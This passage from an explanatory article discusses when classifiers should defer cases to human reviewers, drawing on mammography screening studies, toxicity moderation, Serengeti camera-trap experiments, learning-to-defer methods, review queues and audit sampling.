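| Reader | Cancers found | Healthy examinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Network, with uncertain cases referred | 89.8% | 94.3% |

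The network was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the examinations where its score was extreme, so the two together did better than either alone. The network correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. With a different pair of thresholds, the combination found more of the cancers (93.3%) but cleared only 91.0% of healthy examinations.

The simulation used decisions that radiologists had made while reading the full stream of mammograms, and assumed that they would decide the same way if they saw mostly uncertain ones. The data also contained only cancers that screening had detected, so a cancer that both readers missed couldn't be counted as an error.

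*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a version of this system in live use, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every examination, and the software tagged the least suspicious ones as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

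The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred it for examinations already tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated difference comes from the adjustment.

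The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

The evidence on Pap smears is much more preliminary. Albzour and Lam used each cell image's highest class probability, after temperature scaling, to decide whether to refer it. Their ensemble of two networks could accept 72.8% of the 917 images before its first error, while the better single network could accept only 18.3%. A single confident mistake determines each figure, and nobody could have known either threshold in advance.

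At 72.8% coverage, the ensemble would refer about 249 images, including all 25 that it misclassified. It classified about 90% of the referred images correctly, so a human reviewer would have to be more accurate than that on these images to improve the result. Albzour and Lam didn't test any reviewers. Without referral, the ensemble made fewer errors in total than the single network but missed more abnormal cells (14 versus 10).

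### Routing by uncertainty or by risk

A system can send human reviewers the cases it is least sure about or the cases most likely to be harmful. If $p$ is the estimated probability of cancer, then $p$ is the risk, and $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. An examination with $p = 0.98$ ranks near the top by risk but near the bottom by uncertainty.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, which routed examinations by risk (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*), so every examination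 had at least one human reader.

An earlier analysis found that this reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and another found 29% more detected cancers (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). The 2026 paper examined interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI is 12% lower, but the difference is only between roughly 82 cancers and 93, and could easily be chance. The trial more firmly supports the conclusion that the AI-supported group did not do meaningfully worse. It can't isolate the effect of routing, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University notes.

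Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two kinds of routing directly for toxic online comments. Moderators could review a fixed share of comments, from 0.1% to 20%, and the model decided the rest. Kivlichan and colleagues define *review efficiency* as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If moderators never err,

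$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share reviewed. In the opening example, review efficiency is 34%, and 90% + 0.2 × 34% = 96.8%, the figure for perfect reviewers.

A standard language model was 96.3% accurate on comments from news sites, so it misclassified 3.7% of them. If moderators reviewed 10% of those comments, at most 37% of their reviews could correct an error.

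Sending reviewers the comments with the most uncertain predictions separated toxic from harmless comments better than sending them the comments with the highest toxicity scores, for every model and review budget. On Wikipedia discussions, the choice between these two methods mattered more than the choice of model. With large budgets, though, ranking by toxicity caught more errors per review. The models' false alarms outnumbered their misses, and reviewing the comments with the highest toxicity scores catches false alarms.

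These results favour uncertainty if the aim is to correct the model's errors. Risk may be the better guide if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, or if a platform requires a moderator's approval before it removes anything. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest combining the two in that situation. Their moderators were simulated and always right, so the combined accuracies are upper limits.

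### What reviewers see

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested real people. Their model looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and referred the 1% of images on which its score was least reliable. The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 referred images. For some images they saw the model's guess, for some a notice that the model had deferred, for some both and for some neither. The last row of this table is calculated from the averages in the paper:

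| | No notice of deferral | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Guess hidden | 58.4% right | 61.9% right |
| Guess shown | about 56% right | about 59% right |

The notice improved people's accuracy, perhaps because they concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's guess reduced their accuracy overall. Without a notice, the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly but lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had classified wrongly. People followed the guess most when they were unsure of their own answer.

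Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them. Given these two effects, showing the guess would neither help nor harm overall if the model were right on 63% of the referred images. It was right on only 57.7%, so the guess would still do slight harm. In the opening example, the model is right on 66% of the referred cases, so the guess might help a little. This assumes that people keep relying on the guess to the same degree, but they might adjust as they learn how often it is wrong.

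The participants also tended to get the same images wrong as the model. Without seeing the model's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the images it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting these by the actual mix of referred images gives about 60%, barely better than the model's 57.7%. Individual volunteers on the original Serengeti project were about 96% accurate over all images. They were different people, so comparing the two figures doesn't give the exact drop in accuracy on referred images, but 96% would clearly have been a bad estimate of $h$ for these participants.

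Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the guess affected them somewhat differently. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every task or level of expertise.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The German software limits it by showing its alert only after radiologists have made their own assessment. The normal tag, however, is visible beforehand. Eisemann and colleagues report cancers among tagged examinations in both groups, although the control group's radiologists read without the software:

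| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the software rated normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Share sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The lower detection rate could mean that the tag made some radiologists less careful. But they sent just as many tagged examinations to a conference, and chance alone would produce such a low count in the software group about 3% of the time. Radiologists also chose which examinations to read with the software, so the women in the two groups may have differed.

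Fatigue is another concern when reviewers see only hard cases. The Postal Record (2022) describes keyers in Salt Lake City who read badly written addresses for their entire shift. The Serengeti experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short to show how accuracy changes over a working day. Its notice may also work less well in such a job, because participants saw it on only half the images, whereas keyers know that a machine could not read any of the addresses they see. An employer can measure fatigue by adding cases with known answers throughout the shift and comparing accuracy on them from hour to hour.

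### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold considers only how likely the machine is to be wrong. *Learning to defer* also considers how likely the person is to be right. It sends a case $x$ to a reviewer when

$$P(\text{reviewer right} \mid x) > P(\text{model right} \mid x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose a postal machine meets two kinds of difficult envelope:

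| Envelope | Machine's confidence | Machine right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared by rain | Low | 60% | 55% |
| Continental 1s | High | 30% | 95% |

A confidence threshold sends the smeared envelopes to the human reader, who reads them less accurately than the machine does, and accepts the machine's reading of the continental ones. A classifier trained to defer instead keeps the smeared envelopes and sends the continental ones to the reader, provided it can distinguish the two kinds.

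Bondi and colleagues trace the approach to a 2017 proposal by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who wanted to improve accuracy and fairness. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train one model to both predict and defer.

Google DeepMind (2023) described a medical version called CoDoC, which learns when to rely on an AI system's reading and when to defer to a clinician. In a hypothetical scenario using past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to scans of scarred livers. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

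Confidence is still useful in such systems. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to a learning-to-defer method. For diagnosing fluid around the lung, this reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36%, while the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) stayed at 0.96.

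The main obstacle is the training data, which must include the true answer, the model's answer and a person's answer for each case. An archive of reviewed rejections isn't enough, because it contains no human answers for the accepted cases, some of which the system might do better to defer. The estimates can also become outdated when staff change or when people behave differently because they know they are working with a machine.

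No routing rule can correct a case that both the model and the human reviewer get wrong. On a balanced set of Serengeti images, the model was 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate. Picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 99.4% accuracy, so both were wrong on 0.6% of images. That is more than five times the 0.11% expected if their errors had been independent.

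### Queues and capacity

Reviewers can handle a limited number of cases. Suppose eight reviewers each handle 250 cases a day, exactly enough for the 2,000 rejected cases in the opening example. If the rejection rate rises from 20% to 25%, they receive 500 more cases a day than they can handle, and after five days 2,500 are waiting. Sending a fixed number of cases to review each day prevents this backlog, but the system then has to accept cases that the old threshold would have rejected.

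Delays grow well before reviewers reach full capacity. For one reviewer with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average wait is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \text{average review time},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 80% the wait is four review times, and at 95% it is 19. With 30 seconds per case, that is two minutes or nine and a half. A short wait may not matter for a letter, but it could make a system useless for urgent scans.

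Automating the easy cases also saves less time than you would expect from their number, because they are quicker to read. In the German study, examinations tagged as normal took 39 seconds on average and the others took 67 seconds. The tagged examinations were 59% of the total in the software group but took only about 46% of the reading time.

Bondi and colleagues estimated that referring 1,000 of 109,000 images a month would require at most three hours of human work, instead of 302. They calculated the larger figure at ten seconds per image, although they estimated that easy images take one second. If only the 1,000 referred images are difficult, reading everything would take about 33 hours, so referral would still save about 30 hours a month, but not 300.

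### Unequal review rates

Some groups of cases have to wait for a human reviewer more often than others. USPS's *Postal Facts* reports that machines read nearly 98% of hand-addressed letters and 99.5% of machine-printed mail, so hand-addressed letters are about four times as likely to need reading some other way.

Extra review can help the group that receives it. In the earlier example of 50 continental envelopes, the machine rejected 30 and read only 6 of the other 20 correctly. If human readers get 95% of the rejected envelopes right, overall accuracy on continental mail rises from 40% to 69%, while accuracy on the American-style mail reaches 98.9%.

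Most of the remaining gap comes from the 14 continental envelopes that the machine accepts and misreads. Equalising the review rates by sending fewer continental envelopes to people would widen the gap. If the office can recognise the style, it could send all 50 continental envelopes to people, which would take 20 more reviews and raise the group's accuracy to 95%. An office should therefore compare the groups' final accuracy and waiting times as well as their review rates.

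### Confident errors and random audits

Radiologists in the German study still read every examination, so they found confident errors that reviewers of rejected cases would never have seen. Across both groups, they found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software rated normal. If the software had cleared them automatically, screening would have missed all 45. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, even then, the detection rate in the software group would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, because the alerts helped radiologists find many more cancers than automatic clearing would have missed.

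If a system clears cases automatically, the random checks of accepted cases described earlier can find such errors. In the opening example, where 4% of accepted answers are wrong, an audit of 200 would find about eight errors, but rare errors need far larger audits. At the German rate of 1.7 detected cancers per 10,000 normal-rated examinations, a 95% chance of finding even one would require about 17,400 reviews, or 145 hours of reading at 30 seconds each. Later outcomes can supplement audits. Interval cancers reveal some of what screening missed, including cancers that another radiologist would also have overlooked, and misdirected letters may be returned.

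The audit can also sample cases near the threshold more heavily, for example by checking one in ten of the accepted cases there and one in a hundred of the rest. When the office estimates the overall error rate, each checked case near the threshold counts ten times and each of the others counts a hundred times. The office still needs to check the most confident cases, since a threshold can't catch errors made with high confidence.

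Auditors should make their own decision before they see the machine's answer. If the office mixes audit cases into the ordinary review queue without labelling them, reviewers also get some easier cases between the hard ones. Their answers to the audit cases provide the human data on accepted cases that learning to defer requires. But the office can then no longer tell reviewers when the machine has deferred a case, and telling them improved accuracy in the Serengeti experiment.
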